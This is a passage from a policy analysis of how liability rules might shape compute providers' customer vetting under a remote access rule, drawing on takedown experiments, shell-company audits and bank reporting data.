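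A provider that cares only about money would refuse a customer worth $20,000 to it, even though 999 out of 1,000 such customers are lawful. But it would keep a customer worth $20 million until the chance of a violation reached 80 percent, because only then would the expected penalty equal the profit.

Now suppose the provider can buy a check that is always right. The provider pays *c* for the check whatever the result, and turns away the customer if the check finds a violation. Its expected profit is then (1 − q) × m − c. The table shows the most profitable choice for three customers.

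| Profit from the customer | No check available | Check costs $10,000 | Check costs $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Refuse | Check, then serve if lawful (expected profit $9,980) | Refuse |
| $1 million | Serve unchecked ($975,000) | Check, then serve if lawful ($989,000) | Serve unchecked ($975,000) |
| $20 million | Serve unchecked ($19,975,000) | Serve unchecked ($19,975,000) | Serve unchecked ($19,975,000) |

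The cheaper check lets the provider serve the small customer, but the provider still doesn't use it on the largest one. If a check revealed that the $20 million customer was a violator, the provider would give up $20 million to avoid an expected penalty of $25 million, a gain of $5 million. The chance of that is only one in a thousand, so the check is worth $5,000 to the provider. If the customer were worth more than $25 million, even a free check would have no value, because the provider would make more money by keeping a proven violator.

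Few executives would reason so coldly, especially when a willful violation can lead to prison. But that threat can make them reluctant to find out the truth. Kraakman's survey describes a similar problem with companies that monitor their own employees. Monitoring prevents some misconduct but also uncovers evidence that others can use against the company, so the company may prefer to monitor less.

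The public would usually want the large customer checked. If a violation would do $1 billion of harm, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is an expected harm of $1 million, far more than either check costs. The $10,000 check would become worthwhile for the provider if the penalty rose above $60 million, and the $30,000 check if it rose above $100 million.

How those higher penalties affect small customers depends on what a check costs. If a check costs $10,000, the provider refuses customers worth less than about $10,000 whether the penalty is $50 million or $100 million. If it costs $30,000, doubling the penalty raises the cutoff from $25,000 to about $30,000. A government that wants tough penalties without shutting out startups and university groups should therefore try to make checks cheap, for instance by keeping a reliable public register of company owners or paying part of the cost.

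A fine that grows with the contract also helps. If the fine is twice the contract's value and officials catch half of violators, the expected fine for keeping a known violator equals the contract's full value, which is more than any profit on it. But if officials catch only one violator in ten, the expected fine is a fifth of the contract's value, and a provider with a 30 percent profit margin would still gain by keeping the violator.

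Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose the $10,000 check wrongly flags 2 percent of lawful customers, and the provider refuses everyone it flags. Out of 1,000 customers, the provider would refuse one violator and about 20 lawful customers. It would still use the check on the $20,000 customer, whom it would otherwise refuse, but would stop using it on the $1 million customer, because a 2 percent chance of wrongly losing that customer costs about $20,000. The false positives would therefore fall mainly on small customers, unless the provider rechecked the valuable ones.

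The provider also has to guess *q*, and it may rely on crude signs such as nationality. If it thinks that startups with a Chinese investor are ten times as likely to be violators, the expected penalty for serving one rises to $250,000. The provider would then cut off a lawful startup worth $200,000 to it because the startup has a Chinese investor.

### When companies report too much

A company that must report suspicious customers can protect itself by reporting almost everyone. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks. The authorities use banks' reports of suspicious transactions to decide whom to investigate, and can fine a bank that fails to report money laundering. If the fine is too high, banks also report transactions that are only slightly suspicious, which makes it harder for the authorities to pick out the serious cases.

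An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A provider has 1,000 customers, one of whom is a violator. Ten look suspicious, each with a 5 percent chance of being the violator. Another 190 look slightly odd, at 0.2 percent each, and the remaining 800 look ordinary, at 0.015 percent each. A report costs the provider $2,000 in staff time and goodwill, and officials eventually discover half of the violations it doesn't report.

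If the fine for failing to report the violator is $1 million, it pays to report any customer whose chance of being the violator is above 0.4 percent, so the provider reports the ten most suspicious ones. If the fine is $50 million, the cutoff falls to 0.008 percent, and the provider reports all 1,000. This raises the chance that the authorities receive the violator's name from 50 to 100 percent. But if officials have time to investigate only ten reports and can't tell which customers the provider found most suspicious, their chance of catching the violator falls from 50 to 1 percent.

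Lower fines would reduce the flood of reports, as would a small fee for each one. Officials could also ask companies to rank their suspicions, although a nervous company might rank too many customers as urgent. Pressure to report doesn't inevitably lower the quality of reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones.

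If compute providers had to report only customers who use frontier-scale computing power, excess reports would probably be less of a problem than they are with banks. There are few such customers, so officials could read every report. The risk of too many reports grows as the threshold falls. Under the remote access rule, officials might instead receive too many license applications. An operator could apply to be safe if it was unsure whether a customer counts as Chinese, or whether several small customers together exceed the limit. Unnecessary applications would delay decisions for companies that need a license.

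### How the market for chips could change the predictions

For compute, the theory predicts that providers will refuse too many small customers and scrutinize large ones too little. That prediction depends on how providers do business, and large chip rentals differ from web hosting in several ways.

A customer who rents thousands of chips normally negotiates a contract. That removes many of the obstacles in Hamdani's example. The customer notices at once if the provider cuts it off, and it can produce documents or offer to pay for a more careful check. The parties can also agree in advance what evidence would justify a suspension. A small customer who signs up online on standard terms faces much the same obstacles as the owner of the photographs.

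A risky customer might also get a provider to ask fewer questions by paying more for the chips or promising to cover the provider's fines. Such a promise from a wealthy customer could undo much of the fines' deterrent effect, though one from a shell company would be worth very little. Providers with a stake in an AI developer have another reason to be lenient with it.

The refusal model also assumes that a provider loses all the profit it would have made from a customer it turns away. That is realistic when the chips would otherwise sit idle. During a shortage, the provider can rent the same chips to the next customer in line and loses only the difference in profit between the two. Lawful customers with complicated ownership would therefore find it hardest to get chips when chips are scarce, and providers would be more tempted to accept dubious customers when they have idle chips.

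Reputation could make a provider more careful than fines alone would. After a scandal, a large cloud company might lose government contracts and access to new chips, which effectively raises *L*. But customers also avoid providers known for cutting people off without good reason. Universities faced both pressures over Napster, the music-sharing service. Hamdani reports that about a third of 50 universities surveyed in 2000 had blocked it, but that once the press took an interest, universities refused the music industry's requests to block it.

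Companies can also police each other without being liable. Dourado objected on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) that Lichtman and Posner had overlooked the informal rules internet providers already use to prevent and punish the spread of malicious software. Malicious software spreads between networks, so one provider's carelessness harms the others. Compute providers have less reason to develop such rules, because a secret training run in one data center does no direct harm to the others.

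Newer economic work on online platforms also considers who gets hurt. It models a platform that earns money from users and advertisers and becomes more valuable as more people join. An online marketplace has some reason to keep bad sellers out, because a shopper who buys a dangerous product may never return. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) argues that the analysis also has to account for the many harms that reach people outside a platform. The victims of a dangerous AI model would mostly be such outsiders. They aren't the compute provider's customers and can't take their business elsewhere, so the provider has little commercial reason to check unless the law creates one.

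The law deters a company less when it has little to lose. A neocloud worth $10 million can't pay a $50 million fine, so its expected penalty for serving an unchecked customer is $5,000 instead of $25,000. It would accept the $20,000 customer that a larger provider refused, which would help many honest startups. But violators would naturally choose it too, and its owners might take the risk because, apart from going to prison, the most they could lose is the company.

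## Experiments with false takedown complaints

Hamdani's theory predicts that a host will remove lawful material if the host could be penalized for keeping it and would lose nothing by removing it. Researchers have tested this by posting material they knew was lawful, sending the host a false complaint about it and observing the response.

### Two nineteenth-century texts

In 2003, Christian Ahlert and two colleagues at Oxford set up two websites, one with a major British internet provider and one with a major American provider. Each site displayed part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright. They then complained to both providers on behalf of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider took the site down almost immediately, while the American provider replied with detailed questions (Ahlert 2004, *How Liberty was lost on the internet*).

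The American provider also asked for the statements that US copyright law requires, including one under penalty of perjury, according to a list of removal studies kept by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The researchers stopped there, without signing. Nas (2004) points out in *The Multatuli Project* that the provider might have removed the page if they had signed, because nothing suggested that its staff had looked at the page. Erickson and Kretschmer later wrote that hosts in this experiment removed the material "in nearly all cases", but only one of the two hosts did.

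Nas ran a larger test in 2004 for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group. Using an invented customer's name, Nas posted an 1871 text by the famous Dutch author Multatuli with ten providers. The page gave the year in its first line and stated at the bottom that the work was in the public domain. Nas then wrote to the providers from a Hotmail address, posing as the legal adviser to an invented society and claiming that the society held the copyright. Seven of the ten providers removed the text.

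The fastest provider took less than three hours and told the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another sent him the customer's home address, telephone number and year of birth, which he hadn't requested. Two providers first asked him to fill in a questionnaire. Nas added no new arguments in his answers and gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall. Both providers then gave the customer 48 hours to remove the page.

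Of the three providers that left the text online, only XS4ALL showed that it had read the page. Its lawyer replied, explaining when the author had died. UPC refused because it couldn't verify a complainant who used a Hotmail address. Freeler sent only automatic replies, so the page may have stayed up because nobody dealt with the complaint.

Nas wanted to see what the providers would decide on their own, so the invented customer never answered their messages. This probably increased the number of removals, since a real customer with a business to protect would usually have replied. One of the seven had told the complainant that it would leave the dispute to the police or the courts if the customer claimed to have permission.

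### Seven companies in India

In *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011), who worked with the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, tested new Indian rules on online content. The rules gave companies 36 hours to act on a complaint and banned material that was "disparaging" or could "harm minors in any way", without defining either term. Dara sent flawed complaints to seven prominent companies and kept the companies' names secret.

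| Company | Target of the complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A, a search engine | Three websites "relating to" gambling, one of which only published papers on the mathematics of such games | Argued that the rules didn't apply to it, but removed every page of all three sites |
| B, a news site | One reader's comment about a regional political movement | Removed all 15 comments under the article |
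| C, a news site | One reader's comment in favor of legal gambling, and one of the site's own articles | Removed eight comments and kept the article |
| D, a web portal | The same three websites as for A | Rejected the complaint, but the sites disappeared from its search results |
| E, a search engine | The same three websites | Denied responsibility through its Indian office, then removed the sites after seven days |
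| F, an online shop | A brand of diapers, on the ground that diapers can cause rashes | Refused, and threatened legal action |
| G, a news site | Two comments, one of them written by Dara | Removed both after 12 days |

Dara counts six of the seven as having removed too much. The true number may be five, because company D may have been using E's search engine, in which case the sites would have disappeared from D's results without D deciding to remove them. Two of the three websites did offer gambling, so that complaint was partly plausible, but the search engines also removed those sites' sections for games of skill such as chess. Only one of the three websites replied to Dara, and it had heard nothing about the complaint.

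The companies defended the content they earned money from. The shop hired a law firm when it received a complaint about a product listing. News site C examined and rejected the complaint about its own article, but deleted readers' comments that Dara considered perfectly legal. This fits Hamdani's argument that a company takes more care when it would lose something by removing content. A compute provider could similarly consult its lawyers about a complaint against a large customer, but suspend a small customer without consulting them.

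Several companies also removed far more than Dara had asked for, presumably because deleting everything was easier than judging each item. A compute provider would be similarly tempted if someone complained about one project at a university that rents chips for 40 research groups. Suspending the whole account would be quicker than finding out which group was responsible.

### Hosts that ignored valid complaints

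A host that removes lawful material might fear liability, or might just remove whatever anyone complains about. Seeing how the same host handles a justified complaint helps distinguish the two. Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, tested justified and unjustified complaints on Israeli video and image sites. They made pairs of clips, such as one with copyrighted music and one with the same footage but no music. They uploaded the clips, watched for automatic blocking, and then complained about those that remained.

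*Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, an online catalog of copyright research, reports that a quarter of the video sites and 10 percent of the image sites filtered uploads automatically. After a complaint, half of the video sites but only 12.5 percent of the image sites removed material that infringed copyright. Some sites also removed lawful material, though the entry doesn't say how many. The IPKat's *TILTing perspectives 2017 first part* (2017) reports that Perel told a conference there was no uniform standard behind the removals.

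So the typical image site in this test did too little. These percentages may rest on very few sites, since one site out of eight would give 12.5 percent, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that hosts remove everything out of fear. Some hosts were probably just careless, as Freeler seems to have been in the Dutch test. If a government threatens compute providers with large fines, some might therefore overreact to a tip while others never read it.

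### Small samples and old providers

These tests show that some hosts removed plainly lawful material because an unverified stranger asked them to. They are much less useful for estimating how often this happens. Even if Nas had chosen the ten providers at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of Dutch providers that would have removed the text would be about 35 to 93 percent. The researchers also sent only a few kinds of complaint, mostly about material with little commercial value. And the share of ordinary removals that are wrong depends on how many of the complaints hosts normally receive are false, which these tests don't measure.

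The most recent of the four tests used data from 2013. Large platforms have since automated much of their complaint handling, so the way a Dutch dial-up company responded in 2004 is weak evidence of how YouTube would respond today. It may be more relevant to a small neocloud with no compliance department, where one employee has to decide what to do about an alarming email.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that many researchers in this field have a particular interest in protecting free expression. Bits of Freedom campaigns for it, and Dara held a Google Policy Fellowship while testing rules that applied to search engines. Nas and Dara describe the companies' responses in enough detail for readers to judge them, but the complaints they chose could still have made dramatic results more likely.

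Such tests are also hard to run on a larger scale. Perel warned that they may break websites' terms of use and even computer-crime laws, and called for legal protection for researchers. Testing compute providers would be even harder. A researcher would have to rent a lot of chips and then send a false tip about them, and could be committing a crime if they posed as a government official.

### A laboratory test of hosts and users

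Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, avoided these problems by turning notice-and-takedown into a game. The 148 players were students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, who earned an average of 18 euros. The instructions never mentioned copyright or the internet.

One player acted as the host and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through. Answering "yes" stood for removing the material, and "no" for leaving it online. Half of the mazes had a way through, so half of the imaginary complaints were justified. The other player acted as the user who had posted the material, and got 30 seconds with the maze because users tend to know their own material better than the host does. The payoffs worked as follows:

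- Both players started each round with 10 tokens.
- A removal cost the user 4 tokens, even if it was a mistake. It cost the host nothing.
- Each time the host wrongly left material online, its risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points.
- The user could pay 2 tokens to object. There was only a 25 percent chance that the objection reached the host, which then lost 1 token unless it changed its decision.

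A host could earn at most 50 tokens in a set, so wrongly leaving material online cost it up to 5 tokens on average, while wrongly removing it cost nothing. A host that cared only about money would therefore remove material whenever it was unsure.

Users had little reason to object to a removal, even when they were right. A user who accepted a removal kept 6 tokens. A user who objected finished with 8 tokens if the host restored the material and 4 if it didn't. An objection had a 25% chance of reaching the host, so even if the host restored the material whenever one did, the user would average only 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 tokens.

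The players learned these lessons with practice. Hosts answered 28 percent of the mazes wrongly in the first 15 rounds and 42 percent in the last 15. In those last rounds, 72 percent of their mistakes were wrongful removals, and they removed more than half of the lawful material. Users objected to 20 percent of removals in the early rounds but 12 percent in the later ones. Seven of the later objections reached a host, and only one changed the host's mind.

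Real users may stay silent for other reasons. Fiala and Husovec suggest that users may decide the material isn't worth the trouble, assume the host knows the law better, or fear retaliation. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a 2019 survey by Jon Penney in which only 34 percent of 1,296 people said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing to do so.

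#### Adding an outside judge

In the second half of the experiment, about half of the students played a version with an outside body that could overrule the host. If an objection failed, the user could pay 5 tokens to appeal. A user who won the appeal got the material back and received 8 tokens from the host, while a user who lost got nothing back. Winning left the user with 11 tokens, and losing left them 1 token in debt. If the host wouldn't change its mind, objecting and then appealing was therefore worthwhile only for users who thought they had at least a 58 percent chance of being right.

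The table compares the last 15 rounds of the two versions.

| | No outside body | With outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful material wrongly removed at first (share of all decisions) | 30% | 19% |
| Unlawful material wrongly left online at first (share of all decisions) | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that the user objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Cases with the correct final outcome | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
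| User's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Hosts took down lawful material less often at first, but they also left more unlawful material online. Their overall error rate fell from 42 to 37 percent, which could be due to chance. They became more accurate only on easy mazes, where the share of correct answers rose from 61 to 74 percent. On difficult mazes, the share stayed at about 55 percent, only slightly better than guessing.

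Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the appeals. Users appealed in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 of those appeals. But the outside body that decided appeals in the game never made a mistake, and a real one sometimes would. The evidence is also weaker when each group is compared with itself. Among the students who switched to the version with appeals, the share of correct outcomes rose only from 70 to 75 percent, which could again be chance. Fiala and Husovec think the rise was small partly because hosts make more mistakes as they gain experience, which would hide some of the benefit.

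Husovec argued in a 2019 post on the blog Balkinization that platforms that have to pay for wrongful removals will also learn from them and improve their systems. The experiment couldn't really test this, because players received no general feedback on which answers were right.

Compute customers would probably use paid appeals even more. In the game, an appeal cost more than the material was worth, whereas a startup that has lost access to its chips could face bankruptcy. But the startup might also depend on the same provider for its next project and be afraid to antagonize it.

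Hosts in the game also faced no penalty for following the outside body's decision. A compute provider would need the same protection. Without it, the provider could be punished for following the body's decision that no Chinese company controlled a customer if the government later found that one did. The body would also need access to foreign ownership records, or it would have to guess in the hard cases, as the students did.

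### Tips, rivals and blacklists

The field tests measured how companies respond to an accusation. Even without a victim to complain, a compute provider could receive accusations from officials or from a customer's competitors or former employees.

A tip can change a provider's decision about a customer. In the earlier example of a $50 million penalty, the expected penalty for serving an unchecked customer was $25,000. If a tip raises the chance that the customer is a violator from 0.1 to 5 percent, the expected penalty rises to $1.25 million, and a provider with no way to check would drop a customer worth $1 million. If a reliable check costs $10,000, the provider would do better to investigate first, with an expected profit of $940,000. A government that wants providers to investigate should therefore give them more time than the 36 hours in the Indian rules.

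On these figures, a provider would still be better off keeping a customer worth $20 million. But an official who sends a tip will probably watch how the provider responds, which makes a penalty more likely. The tip could also be used as evidence that the provider knew about a violation, even if the provider doubted the tip at the time.

Providers may be especially reluctant to question the government. Lawfare describes an Israeli government unit that asks platforms to remove material for breaking the platforms' terms of use. Some platforms give its requests priority and may examine them less closely. A compute provider could likewise suspend a customer under its standard contract after an informal call from an official, and the customer might never learn that the government was involved.

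Competitors have a motive to make false complaints when chips are scarce. A startup could falsely tell a rival's provider that a Chinese fund secretly controls the rival, then rent the chips itself after the provider cuts the rival off. The provider should at least check who is complaining and ask for evidence, as UPC did. Requiring a sworn statement would also help, though it deters only people who are afraid to lie under oath. The Dutch questionnaires show that written answers are of little use if nobody checks them.

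A provider can check whether its customer is the company on a blacklist or just has a similar name, but it usually can't tell whether the company belongs there. Nas's invented customer could have moved the Multatuli text to another host, but every provider may refuse a company that officials have wrongly blacklisted.

The experiments are a weaker guide to the routine vetting of new customers, because nobody has accused the customer of anything and the provider can wait for documents before it supplies any chips. The provider's worst mistake may be to accept false papers from a shell company, which none of the experiments tested.

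## Studies of identity checks at incorporation agents, banks and domain registrars

A new customer can show a compute provider a genuine certificate of incorporation and still hide who controls the company. In many countries, anyone can set up a shell company, which has no real business of its own, within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies are lawful, but if nobody recorded who controls one, its papers can't be used to trace that person. In 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok turned up North Korean weapons bound for Iran. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that a New Zealand shell company had leased the plane and that there was no information on who controlled the company.

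The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sets international standards that require governments to be able to find the real owner of any company. In practice, much of the work falls to incorporation agents, the firms that file the paperwork to create companies for other people. Like compute providers, these agents earn money from the customers they have to check.

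### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company and keep his affairs confidential. In most of the emails, the consultant asked which identity documents the agent would need.

The researchers randomly varied the emails. In the ordinary version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government purchasing. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

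Agents met the standard if they asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document or refused the business. Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did neither, and 22 percent offered a company without asking for any identification. The table shows the results for the international sample, which included only a few US agents.

| Agent's response | Ordinary customer (1,118 emails) | Corruption risk (429 emails) | Terrorism risk (425 emails) |
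|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

Agents treated risky-looking customers differently, but mostly by not replying to them. By Findley and colleagues' counts, 33 percent of the agents who replied to the corrupt-looking consultant asked for certified documents, compared with 34 percent of those who replied to the ordinary consultant. Findley and colleagues say that agents who replied to the corrupt-looking consultant were less likely to demand these documents, but the larger gap in their table arises because fewer agents replied to him.

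The researchers attribute most of the silence to disorganization or lack of interest. They sent a harmless follow-up message to agents who had never answered, and more than 90 percent ignored that too. But because the emails were assigned at random, disorganized agents should have been about equally common in each group. So the extra 9 and 13 percentage points of silence were probably a reaction to the customer.

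Under the FATF's "risk-based approach", an agent should ask a risky customer for more proof. Some agents instead dropped the customer without asking for anything, which would have denied a real Lebanese charity consultant a service he was entitled to. The experiment can't show how much his nationality mattered, because the emails also changed his employer.

Threats and bribes had modest effects. Mentioning penalties from the FATF made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure rules reduced offers of an anonymous company from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. When the consultant offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of emails that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, but he didn't get more offers of an anonymous company.

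Agents in tax havens were the strictest. A customer would have had to approach about 25 on average to find one that required no identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In the US sample, only 10 of 1,722 agents asked for certified documents. The United States didn't license or regulate these agents, so many probably broke an international standard without breaking any US rule. Several countries that did regulate agents had near-perfect records, which suggests that identity checks can work when a regulator inspects the companies that do them.

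The experiment measured only what agents said they would require. Some agents might have asked for more before they completed a sale, and others might have accepted a forged passport. The researchers never bought a company, because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime.

### Ten years later, and at the banks

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) caution in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the two groups of agents were different, so the small decline in compliance may not be real. But compliance showed no sign of improvement, even though many countries had tightened their laws between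 the two tests.

Britain and the European Union promoted public registers of company owners, a popular reform during those years. The registers didn't require proof, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". Unless someone verifies the entries, such a register is of little use to a compute provider with a dishonest customer.

For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up a dozen real companies and asked banks around the world for corporate accounts. The companies sent more than 15,000 emails to roughly 5,000 banks, according to PoliSciData's *Global Experiment*. The banks treated companies that showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion almost the same as those that looked harmless, even though banks have stricter rules and larger compliance departments than incorporation agents.

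The banks also paid little attention to how much money they might make from a customer. In an earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that raising the company's stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million made no significant difference. This result is hard to reconcile with any model in which companies weigh a customer's value against the expected penalty. The researchers suggest that bank employees mostly follow routines, and an employee who answers inquiries with a standard form isn't calculating the risk of a fine.

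A compute provider may behave more as the economic model predicts, since a request for 5,000 chips is unlikely to get a standard reply. The bank experiment also covered only the first contact, and a bank might look more closely before opening an account. But the results suggest that if providers are given a fixed list of documents to collect, their employees may accept any customer whose file is complete.

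### Nearly five million suspicious-activity reports

Banks must also watch customers after they open an account. If a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime, a US bank files a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN also received 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which businesses must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious.

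It is unclear how many suspicious-activity reports help to solve crimes, because law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.) The available figures suggest that investigators use the reports more as an archive than as an alarm:

- IRS criminal investigators searched the reports in 94 percent of their cases in 2025, but only 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened *began* with a report.
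- More than 72 percent of the staff GAO surveyed at six federal agencies had used the reports in investigations, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020).
- In five FBI programs, about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports named people under investigation in 2025. That equals roughly 0.4 percent of the reports filed that year, though other agencies and programs use them too.

For compute, this supports leaving most records with the provider until investigators need them. Requiring providers to guess which customers are suspicious may add less, and could produce the large number of weak reports that the crying-wolf model predicts.

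The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports each year since 2014. The remote access rule's limit on computing power could become outdated faster. If chips became four times as fast, about 190 of them would reach the limit instead of 760.

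The cost of these checks is uncertain. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers much more than reporting. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, so by this estimate, these institutions spend almost $180 for every dollar FinCEN spends. At 11 banks that GAO studied, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs, and reporting for 28 percent.

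The Treasury is still trying to measure compliance costs. It plans a pilot survey of money services businesses, which include money-transfer firms, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

### Lawful customers who lost their bank accounts

A bank can drop a whole group of risky customers instead of judging each one, a practice known as de-risking. In 2015, companies that sent money from the United States to Somalia lost their bank accounts during a crackdown on money laundering. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of such rules, a federal regulator ordered one bank to close these accounts unless it could be reasonably sure that the money's source and destination were legitimate. The bank had to vouch for the transfer companies' own customers, many of whom were supporting relatives.

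A compute provider that rents chips to a reseller faces a similar problem, because the remote access rule also covers the reseller's customers. The provider could investigate all of them, but it would be easier to stop serving resellers. That would hurt startups and researchers who need only a few chips and can't negotiate directly with a large provider.

Officials have also pressured banks over businesses that were legal but unpopular. Anthony (2025), also writing for Cato, describes Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department program that ran from 2013 to 2017. The program treated banks as a convenient place to stop crime, but it also targeted payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. Officials can use intermediaries against lawful businesses for the same reason they can use them against criminals.

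Customers whose bank accounts are closed may never learn why. Inside Climate News' *The Latest Tactic for Silencing Ecuador’s Environmental Defenders* reports on activists who lost their accounts. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law specialist whom the outlet interviewed, said that customers generally cannot find out whether a government pressured their bank for political reasons. US banks are also forbidden to reveal that a suspicious-activity report exists, as regulators reminded them in September 2026 (OCC (2026)). This secrecy prevents criminals from learning that someone has reported them, but it also makes it impossible for innocent customers to correct a mistake. If a law on compute copied it, a startup might be unable to discover that its provider had confused it with another company.

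These cases show which lawful customers risk losing their bank accounts, but not how many do. Critics of the rules collected several of the cases, and banks also close accounts for ordinary commercial reasons. The shell-company experiment is better evidence that risk signals can lead firms to turn customers away, because the researchers randomly assigned which customers would look risky.

### Identity checks for web addresses

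Domain registrars sell web addresses and collect buyers' contact details, but for years they barely checked those details. In 2010, the research organization NORC studied a sample of registrations for ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. Only 23 percent of the records were fully accurate, although the test was strict and many of the others were partly right.

ICANN's 2013 contract with registrars requires them to confirm that a customer's email address or telephone number works. This shows that somebody can receive a message there but doesn't identify them, so a fraudster can pass with a new email account.

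China went much further in December 2009, when the organization that runs the .cn domain began requiring paper documents such as a business license. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, compared registration records with samples of spam and found that spammers largely stopped registering new .cn addresses but moved to Russia's .ru domain. The policy also barred private individuals from registering .cn addresses, which shut out many people who had done nothing wrong.

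A strict check can reduce abuse at the companies that apply it, even if total abuse falls much less. Spammers could switch easily because an address ending in .ru worked just as well and cost little. A customer who needs thousands of advanced chips has fewer alternatives.

### Finding a compute customer's ultimate parent

Shell companies make the remote access rule's headquarters test hard to apply. Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to rent 2,000 chips in a Malaysian data center. It could have an agent form a shell company in a country with lax checks, then have that company set up a subsidiary in Singapore to sign the rental contract. The documents would all be genuine and would not mention Shanghai. At the rate found in the second experiment, the Shanghai company would need to send about ten emails to find an agent who asked for no identification.

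Egan and Heim expected ownership information to be easy to get, because companies already have to give it to their banks, and providers could check it against government registers. That is now less certain because the US government has eliminated most of its requirements for companies to report their owners, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. A compute provider will often have to rely on what the customer says, or on foreign registers that may contain false entries.

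The Treasury is also relaxing the rules for banks. On November 17, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department released the remote access rule, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to collect the same ownership information each time an existing business customer opens another account. The proposal would make permanent an exemption already in force, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) reports FinCEN's estimate that businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the institutions covered by the rule.

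The law firm WilmerHale welcomes the change because repeating the same questions annoys customers and achieves little. Compute providers that asked for ownership documents with every new order would likewise burden honest customers, while a single check at the start would miss a later takeover by a Chinese company. It would make more sense to check again when ownership changes or when a customer suddenly wants many more chips.

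Compute providers have a large advantage over banks because they have far fewer customers to investigate. Spending two weeks on each of 100 large customers would take about four years of staff time, which a big cloud company could easily afford. Large customers are also harder to disguise. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 chips would cost about $13 million a year. If a month-old company with no product or known investors can pay that, the provider has good reason to ask where the money comes from.

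This makes thorough checks feasible, but providers may still not carry them out. Agents in poor countries outperformed those in rich ones, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Findley and colleagues add that every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of major international banks, has had a money-laundering or related scandal. The advantage also shrinks for a neocloud if the rule pools its small customers.

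A customer could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several providers, none of which would see everything the customer had rented. US banks can share information about suspected money laundering with each other, and FinCEN says that more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so. About 65,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2025, 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing. Egan and Heim want compute providers to share information too, but warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about their customers.

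## Audits of real takedown requests and automated filters

The experiments with invented complaints show how hosts respond to a false accusation, but not how many of the accusations they normally receive are false. To estimate that, researchers have to check real takedown requests one at a time. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) did this in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* with requests from 2013, almost all of which went to Google.

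### Checking 1,826 requests by hand

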